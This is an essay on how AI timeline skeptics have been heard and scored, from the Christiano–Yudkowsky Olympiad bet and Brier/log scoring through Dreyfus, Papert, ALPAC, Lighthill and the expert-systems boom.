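# Skeptics of technology timelines: how they are heard or ignored, and what their track records show

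## What timeline skepticism is and how to score it

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. Engineers, investors and governments plan around timelines. Most fields have a few timeline skeptics, who expect the technology to arrive clearly later than the people around them do.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The contest gives the world's best secondary-school students six hard problems each year. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, put it at 8%, and published both forecasts with their terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International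 Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) relays the exam conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools, no internet, and proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Christiano was the skeptic of the pair, though both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Their forecasts would have been identical if they had answered only "yes" or "no", which is one reason to state a timeline as a probability, ideally one for each year.

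They also had trouble with the arrival criterion, the stated event that counts as the technology having arrived. An existing challenge for AI builders required contestants to release their program publicly before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky feared that this condition could prevent a "yes" even if the ability existed, so he restated his forecast to cover only the technical capability. Christiano also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem. Commenters questioned that criterion because a problem that defeats students can be easy for a machine. For example, a program with the right algebra routine can prove one inequality from 2005 in a single line.

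### A minority of whom?

The prevailing view is the forecast that most members of a named group hold, so a person can be a skeptic relative to one group but not another. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported when three groups expected an AI to succeed, 80% of the time, at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions), and 2037 among the American public. A programmer who answers 2037 is therefore a skeptic relative to the experts, by seven years, but not relative to the public.

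The contrast can be sharper inside an AI laboratory. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's first report on its standing panel of experts, compared such statements with the panel's slower median forecast. The public's median forecast showed even less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons. An Anthropic engineer who doubted Amodei's date could therefore be the only doubter in a meeting at work but share the majority view among the public.

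Such engineers may not be alone. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people in pairs and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for the five leading companies it listed, so this is weak evidence about any one laboratory. Still, the disagreement may be between a few chief executives and nearly everyone else.

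The prevailing view also changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. A researcher who answered 2060 both times would have been close to the median in the first survey and thirteen years later than it in the second.

### What the doubt is about

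People called skeptics may be doubting quite different things. Four targets cover most cases:

- The date. The statistician Nate Silver gave AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen gave it one or two; the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* set the two side by side in October 2025.
- The method. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster himself, suspected in 2025 that large language models were the wrong tool for forecasting, as he recalls in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).
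- Whether the thing is possible at all. A philosopher might hold that no program could ever understand a sentence, whoever builds it and however long they take.
- Whether it will be affordable and widely used. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that realistic near-term use of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The last target concerns deployment, the spread of a working technology into ordinary use, and economists and AI specialists may disagree most about it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked both groups to estimate the odds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and economic growth under each. Different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the disagreement over long-run outcomes than different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.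 Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year around 2050, compared with 5.3% for the median AI expert.

Forecasters can also accept the same benchmark numbers and still disagree about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, and Eli Lifland, whose median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do nearly all intellectual work that people do) was around 2031. A crucial difference between them is how much they think can be learned from benchmark scores about progress toward human-level AI. Erdil could therefore be right or wrong about AGI whatever the benchmark results are.

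An arrival criterion can include one of these doubts without anyone noticing. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system on commercial sale that outperforms strong professionals across non-physical occupations and costs no more than five times the human labor it replaces. Someone who expects the ability soon but the low price late has to give a late date. The median expert's answer was 2050, but this was conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The other 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", and including it makes the chance of AGI by 2050 nearer 40% than 50%.

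### Quoted, believed, acted on

A skeptic can be heard to three degrees. Journalists and opponents may quote the forecast, listeners may believe it and shift their own probabilities, or someone may act on it by making a different decision. Quotations are easy to count. Belief is harder to measure because it requires asking the same people the same question twice, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel. Action shows up in budgets, contracts and cancelled projects.

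None of the three guarantees the next. A newspaper may quote a doubter for balance without changing any reader's mind. People can also act on a skeptic's view without much belief in it. A ministry that gives the skeptic one chance in five of being right may still pay for a fallback plan because it is cheap. Skeptics whose advice is acted on may also have poor judgment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Security Guard*, a set of parables from 2022, includes a queen whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. She punishes the adviser who raises a false alarm and promotes those who always confidently tell her that nothing will happen. They have a 61% chance of getting through five hundred years without an error. In the story, the eruption comes after that, when only such advisers are left.

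### Two scores

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasters had been contentious for half a century. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they thought. His score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the size of the one-sided version used here.

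It works because honesty is the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and announces *q*. She expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can do nothing about the second term on the right. The first is zero only if she announces what she believes.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A single Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a person who gives 0% to something that then happens scores infinity. The log score therefore heavily penalizes skeptics who say "never" when they mean "not for a long time" if the event then happens.

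If Yudkowsky's figure for the Olympiad is taken as exactly 16%, the Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, and the log scores are 2.53 and 1.83. The log scores differ by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano had suggested in advance that, if the two men started with equal weight, an AI winning gold should give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight of his own (one "bit" of credit), while no AI winning gold should give his own forecasts only 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's (an eighth of a bit). When a commenter objected that doubling was far too large an update for one lightly researched question, Christiano largely agreed.

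Both formulas require a probability, and some reported percentages are not probabilities. Early accounts of the institute's panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had instead estimated what share of panelists would later pick the rapid scenario as the best match to reality, and an expected vote share of 23% is compatible with almost any probability of rapid progress. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*.

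### Ten years of "not yet"

Now suppose a technology arrives in year 10, and that three people have each been giving a constant yearly chance, the probability that it arrives this year given that it has not arrived before (statisticians call this the hazard). The doubter gives 2%, the moderate 10% and the enthusiast 30%. As timelines, those numbers put even odds on arrival by year 35, year 7 and year 2. Adding up the yearly scores gives:

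| | Doubter (2%) | Moderate (10%) | Enthusiast (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, after nine years | 0.0036 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Brier, after year 10 | 0.964 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Log, after nine years | 0.18 | 0.95 | 3.21 |
| Log, after year 10 | 4.09 | 3.25 | 4.41 |

Each uneventful year adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the doubter's Brier total. After nine such years that total is one twenty-fifth of the moderate's, and anyone choosing an adviser by track record would choose the doubter. When the technology arrives in the tenth year, it adds 0.98², or about 0.96, to the doubter's total. That is more than 260 times what the doubter accumulated over the previous nine years, and it puts the moderate ahead.

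The doubter still finishes ahead of the enthusiast on both scores, because predicting arrival far too early also hurts a forecaster's score, though the penalty is spread over several years. The ranking depends heavily on the arrival date. Had the technology arrived in year 3, the enthusiast would have won. The doubter comes out best if it takes until year 17 on the Brier score, or year 20 on the log score. Arrival within ten years was not very surprising even by the doubter's own forecast, which gave it an 18% chance. One technology arriving once is thin evidence about any forecaster. Testing whether forecasters are calibrated, so that their 10% forecasts come true about 10% of the time, takes many separate questions, and nine years of "not yet" about the same machine are closer to one question than to nine.

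Counting correct calls is worse than using either score. All three people thought arrival unlikely in every year, so each was right nine times out of ten and they all get the same count.

Meteorologists learned in 1884 that a forecaster can be right most of the time by always predicting that a rare event won't happen. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But it would have missed all 51 tornadoes, while Finley correctly forecast 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms.

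Astral Codex Ten makes the same complaint about a futurist who answers every announcement with "no it won't". He has the best Brier score in his field, yet a rock with a slogan to that effect chiseled into it could replace him. This is a little unfair to the score, because if big changes really are that rare, a low probability is the right forecast and deserves a good mark. The futurist's failing is that he can't tell one announcement from another. Brier tested for this by comparing a forecaster with someone who always states the long-run average. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A constant forecast of 30% scores 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, and the real forecasts scored 0.19, so the forecaster had some ability to tell wet occasions from dry ones.

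A technology that has never existed has no long-run average to base a forecast on. Skeptics and enthusiasts can each pick the comparison that supports their view, and I suspect no formula can determine which comparison is fair.

### Moved criteria and remembered cases

Scores also go wrong when someone changes the arrival criterion afterwards. Writing the criterion down in detail beforehand helps prevent this. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges chatting by text would fail to tell it from a person. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) set the rules: three judges would each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece. In 2014 the organizers of a different test declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Although he had $20,000 at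 stake, Kurzweil declined to claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

The forecasts by Silver and Cowen had no such rules. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity on the institute's own test of forecasting skill. That is close to Cowen's date and far from Silver's. But "parity" there meant that the difference between the best AI entries and the superforecasters' median was too small to detect, and a defender of Silver could ask for a clear win instead. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions and moved on to whether it could handle conditional ones ("if this party wins, what happens to the stock market?"). That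 is a sensible next question, but it would not justify marking the old forecast "still open". De Neufville handled his own case better by writing that his 2025 "can't compete" claim was probably true at the time, and that AI forecasters were now close to human performance.

Selective memory can bias a track record before anyone scores it. An article in Wired observed in 2002 that people remember the tiny fraction of predictions that came true, partly because forecasters who want the credit remind them. Collecting predictions afterwards does not correct this bias if the collector chooses the famous ones. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public claims about AI, and by September 2026 one of its five settled forecasts, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. A reader would conclude that AI is overhyped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress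 wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, the public and company heads, and concluded nearly the reverse. Most people had expected too little progress, and it was mainly the company heads who had expected modestly too much.

The two results are reasonably consistent. Loud claims come largely from company heads, and the ledger counts a deadline missed by however little as a miss, whereas Todd found that what these people promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Each tally describes only the forecasts included in it. It is safer to choose those forecasts before the results are known, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did with his dated predictions. Otherwise the list will mostly contain skeptics who scoffed at something that later became famous, because people forget those who correctly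 doubted a machine that no one remembers.

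## Early AI: doubts that first successes would extend

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, and the two men were already building programs that solved problems by rules of thumb, or heuristics. The printed speech, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four predictions. Within ten years:

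- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics credited with real aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements about computer programs.

Four decades after Simon's prediction about chess, a professor emailed him to ask for the reference. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, told him to read the whole article to understand the reasons for the predictions. Those reasons were early successes. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's list of them: one program found proofs in logic, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. But Simon warned his audience that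 there were still very few such programs.

No computer was close to winning the chess title in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. He had given no probabilities. If he had claimed only even odds of a computer champion within ten years, with the same chance every year, a wait of at least forty years would have had a probability of one in sixteen. Even this much milder forecast would have scored badly.

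The chess forecast is the easiest of the four to score because it is clear what would count as success. Simon could already report in 1957 that a competent judge found the Illinois music interesting, but he never said how many critics would be enough. The forecast about psychology depends on what counts as a theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon's view that programs simulating human thought are theories in the same sense as the equations of physics. Few people besides Simon would have accepted that view.

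Two other forecasts were much broader. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving, so he may not have meant that machines would match people at everything. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997.

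### How many people believed this

Muehlhauser concluded that enthusiasm about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people now exaggerate what some of the best-known forecasts implied. In the most extreme one, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation is probably unreliable, because Minsky denied having said it, other researchers complained of invented quotations, and the reporter got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

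I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, is a more useful example because he kept publishing dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he predicted that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 forecast.

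The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. So at least by then, people who doubted Minsky's "generation" were in the majority. The survey came after several years of disappointments, so it is weak evidence of what people believed in 1960.

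The vast majority of early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level machines. Muehlhauser thinks doubters may have had less reason than optimists to write one down. If so, the published record makes the whole field look more hopeful than it was.

Some of the doubters were eminent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming in the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told a 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers and listed things they did badly. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read print faster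 than a person. Pierce said such bets were nice, but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

### What Dreyfus argued

The best-known doubter was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and according to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through this connection to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by arguing that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had quick success with easy cases and then stalled.

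Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958. In its last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter wrote a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he said hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but the three years passed without machines doing so. When researchers called such results first steps, Dreyfus replied that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

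Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because they lacked forms of information processing that people use to solve these problems. One was *fringe consciousness*, an awareness of things one is not attending to. Simon had published the spoken thoughts of a chess player who first noticed that an opposing rook had no defender and only then started to work through moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought this one could not have found the rook by checking everything. He thought the look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to it. He called this "zeroing in" and the calculation that followed "counting out", and programs could do only the second.

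Another was the ability to *tell the essential from the accidental*. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program that solved a simplified version of a logic problem and then filled in the details. Before it could run, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations by hand into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that took insight.

Dreyfus named a third ability, *ambiguity tolerance*, which means settling the meaning of something only as far as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither needs a distance in feet. Dreyfus drew here on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a respected researcher on machine translation. In a story Bar-Hillel imagined, a boy finds his toy box, and one sentence reads "The box was in the pen." Readers know the relative sizes of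 toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, so they understand at once that "pen" means a playpen. A computer would need an endless supply of such facts. Dreyfus added that even if someone could store them all, no machine could search the list each time a word was ambiguous. He thought that recognizing a face or a painter's style took all three abilities together.

Dreyfus agreed that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain is a physical object. But he argued that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He also conceded that no one could say in advance how closely clever shortcuts might approximate human results.

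His case for a definite limit therefore rested on the information a computer would need. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past form, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A program that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that left them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

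From this Dreyfus derived four areas of intelligent activity:

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memory games, trial and error in mazes, word-by-word dictionaries | Good |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, logic with a known procedure | Good, and the only area of unqualified success |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Slight, because the possibilities are too many to count out |
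| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, ill-defined problems | None |

He concluded that significant progress on chess or everyday language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain. In the meantime, he wanted people and computers to work together. In chess, for example, a player would pick out the promising lines of play and a machine would work through the possible moves.

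Dreyfus gave no date and no probability. He wrote that the boundary "may be near", which no one can grade with a Brier score.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, answered with a long and very angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. The memo recounts how Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT while a second article by Dreyfus was in press, and Dreyfus lost badly.

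Dreyfus protested that his sentence was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. Papert then asked whether Greenblatt's chess program counted as one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had ruled out for digital computers. If a program that played good tournament chess did not count, then Dreyfus had ruled out only superhuman machines, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluded. If it did count, his method for locating the limits of digital computers had failed its first test.

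Dreyfus's ping-pong argument contains a similar mistake. He had seen that MIT's robot arm took minutes to pick up a block, and reasoned that it could hardly finish its calculations before a ball arrived. Papert explained that the delay came from the robot's electronic eye, a slow type the team had chosen because it made programs easy to change. Slightly different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second, and the same robot had already caught a ball thrown to it. Whether an arm can move fast enough is a routine engineering question. Papert added that he had started the story of the ping-pong robot himself, as a joke.

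Papert also checked the arithmetic behind Dreyfus's claim that checkers programs succeeded partly because they could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. He put the average number of legal moves at about seven, which makes roughly 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves. At a millionth of a second for each, a computer would need some 2,500 years to choose one move. Chess has more legal moves per position, about thirty, but this is only a difference of degree, so Dreyfus had no sharp line between his simple and complex formal areas.

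Several of Dreyfus's proofs of impossibility were also flawed. He held that a computer could not use context to settle the meaning of words, because it would have to settle every word before it could settle any other. Papert pointed out that the same reasoning would make it impossible to solve *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to think of a method as evidence that there was none. People also overlook factors like the allergies and quarrels in Dreyfus's horse race example.

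Papert distinguishes four barriers in his most useful passage for anyone making a timeline. Some things are impossible for any finite machine. Others require a theory that nobody has yet, money, or enough talented people. Papert believed that intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and not from one special faculty, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and the main obstacles were money and people. On this view, a few small experiments on small computers were little guide to what a computer a million times bigger might do.

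Papert's reply to Dreyfus is strong, but it hardly defends Simon's dates. If intelligence needs very large systems, and the money and people to build them are missing, then ten years was far too short. Papert offered no date himself.

### Marking Dreyfus by what he doubted

Dreyfus was right about the symbolic method, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to search through. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 paper he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admitted that he could not know how the paper would have struck him without fifty years of hindsight. But the problems Dreyfus picked out, such as relevance, context and common knowledge, turned out to be the hard ones, and researchers who thought a few more heuristics would solve them were mistaken.

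Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Within two years, Greenblatt's program showed that a digital computcould play a good game, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion. Deep Blue succeeded partly because it could discard most moves without losing too many good ones, which Dreyfus had said no one knew how to do. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) estimated that it followed an average of perhaps four or five branches per move, and reported that its builders credited better chess knowledge as well as speed. Still, people who relied on Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right to bet against a computer champion by 1967, as would people who simply knew the game. One of them, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalls laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

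Dreyfus's doubts are harder to score against neural networks. These networks learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, which fits what he said was missing. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, compare fringe consciousness to the patterns learned by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its network takes in the whole board and suggests a few promising moves, and a search then works through them, a process very close to zeroing in and counting out.

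AlphaZero, however, runs on digital computers. Muehlhauser generously takes Dreyfus's "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the symbolic techniques of the day, and parts of the paper support that reading. But Dreyfus also wrote of "non-digital automata" as the long-run hope, and the only other route he considered was to solve the equations of brain chemistry, whereas neural networks are neither. He even mentioned a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated its own features for recognizing letters, but set it aside because it had handled only five letters. The fairest judgment is probably that his diagnosis was right but he was wrong about what kind of machine was needed. Sharkey, a philosopher sympathetic to his criticism of early AI, complains that Dreyfus's approach left Dreyfus too receptive to neural networks.

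### Reception at RAND and MIT

According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND delayed publishing Dreyfus's paper, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason not to print it. Armer had reason to dislike the conclusion, since Dreyfus used one of Armer's essays as an example of misplaced optimism. The paper became a RAND best seller, and in 1972 Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

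Papert's memo shows the anger at MIT. He called Dreyfus incompetent and irresponsible, and wrote that his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same opinions and expressed them just as well. Some of the anger was fair. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about his chess program's failures and then hinting, in a 1962 article, that success was close. Papert showed that the article described people following written rules, not a computer, and that a paper calling the programs "mediocre", which Dreyfus himself had quoted, appeared four months later.

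Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and that those who did often misrepresented him in ways that are clear from reading the original. The *New Yorker* and other magazines repeated the story of the ten-year-old, but there is little sign that anyone who controlled a research budget acted on what Dreyfus wrote.

### Translation: the first critique with money behind it

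Dreyfus reported that five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. In a 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field himself, explained that many colleagues had thought a working system was close because they had quickly solved a large number of problems, but these were the easy ones. He claimed that his example of the box in the pen nearly proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, and not only in the near future. Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook "grim" in 1963, and his laboratory at Harvard dropped its work on Russian.

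Bar-Hillel was a skeptic, but he did not forecast everything well. He mocked a colleague for promising that within two years a machine would read a printed page, then relayed an estimate that a reliable and versatile one would take five. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that the five years were up. Papert replied that reading print was easy in principle and that the hard part was doing it more cheaply than a typist.

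The agencies funding translation research asked for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, who had been unimpressed by Minsky's bets, and Oettinger was a member. In 1966 the committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. A textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government then canceled all its funding for translation projects.

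The committee's finding was much more modest than that of Bar-Hillel, who had argued that good automatic translation could never be done. The committee only had to decide whether the agencies were likely to get anything useful soon, and it was right about that. A Canadian system began translating weather bulletins in the late 1970s, but their vocabulary is tiny. Google launched a free service for general text in 2006, using statistics from existing translations, and began moving it to neural networks in 2016.

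Bar-Hillel's own forecast was only partly right. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which kind of pen the box was in, and programs now do this routinely. But he also wrote that machines unable to learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word, would never translate consistently well, and the systems that finally succeeded do learn. It is hard to say whether the cuts delayed these systems, because they needed more digital text and computing power than anyone had in 1966.

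### Lighthill and combinatorial explosion

In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published an assessment of AI research that it had commissioned from James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field. His main technical criticism was that methods which work on toy problems fail on real ones because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with every step. With about thirty legal moves in each chess position, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means 656 billion. Dreyfus had made the same point about exponential growth eight years earlier.

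McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also objected to Lighthill's division of the field into automation, the study of the brain, and robot building as a bridge between the two. This division left no place for what McCarthy thought AI was, the study of intelligence in its own right, whether or not it helped factories or biologists.

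McCarthy's first point is correct, since Newell was writing about the difficulty in the 1950s, but it does not answer Lighthill, because researchers can know about an obstacle for twenty years without finding a way past it. His second point is stronger because it concerns what the money was for. The two men may not have disagreed much about dates. In 1977 McCarthy put the wait at "five to 500 years", and said that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. Someone with that view can still want the research to continue, since ten years without a breakthrough is little reason to stop working on a problem that might take centuries.

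The British government stopped supporting AI research in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. US military funding for AI also fell around this time, but Congress had by then required the Defense Department to favor research tied to military missions, so Lighthill was not solely responsible for the decline in funding. Historians disagree about how severe the slump was. Some date the first "AI winter" from 1973, while Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field, thought of 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Britain restored the funding in the 1980s, after Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.

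## Expert systems: warnings from inside a boom

When governments began spending heavily on AI again in the early 1980s, they were most excited about expert systems. These programs give advice on one narrow subject, such as blood infections, by applying rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. Dreyfus and Lighthill had criticized AI from outside the field, but many of the warnings about expert systems came from people inside it and appeared in the field's own magazine.

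### How an expert system works

Each rule pairs a condition with an action. Here are three invented rules for checking orders of computer parts:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller board for it, add a controller board.
2. If there are more boards than slots in the cabinet, add a second cabinet.
3. If there are two cabinets but only one power supply, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer whose cabinet is full orders a disk drive. At first only rule 1 applies. But the new controller needs a slot, so rule 2 applies, and the second cabinet makes rule 3 apply, so the order grows from one part to four. No rule mentions both disk drives and power supplies. A separate program, the *inference engine*, connects them by repeatedly comparing the rules with the order until no rule applies. In principle, a company can extend the system by adding a rule, without changing the engine.

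### XCON, Japan and DARPA

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the expert system that convinced businesses that the technology was useful. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) often ordered computers with essential parts that were missing or incompatible. DEC's technical editors had to catch these mistakes, and many attempts to automate their work had failed, as DEC's Stephen Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*. McDermott's program, called R1 and later XCON, arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

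Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings from XCON at $25 million a year. DEC boasted of more than $40 million, but Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes that this figure included a related system. Other companies were generalizing from one very well-chosen problem because, according to Time, XCON was for several years the only commercial expert system by which they could judge the technology.

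Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which brought together government, industry and universities, aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless their government spent heavily too. He had co-founded two companies that sold expert-system tools, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, judges that his campaign raised money but that the fears behind it were unfounded.

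The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. *ARPA and SCI*, a review that quotes the program's historians at length, reports that existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA promised 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second.

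Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and was one of the program's architects, doubted that it should promise applications, because he thought research was too uncertain. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, seems to have known this too, but Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that he saw such promises as necessary to get a larger budget. Cooper's approach persuaded Washington.

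### What was wrong with rules

A "knowledge engineer" has to get every rule out of an expert. The engineer interviews the expert, drafts some rules, tries them on test cases and goes back to the expert when the answers are wrong. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hoped that better tools would speed this up enormously, and hired IntelliCorp and Teknowledge to build them.

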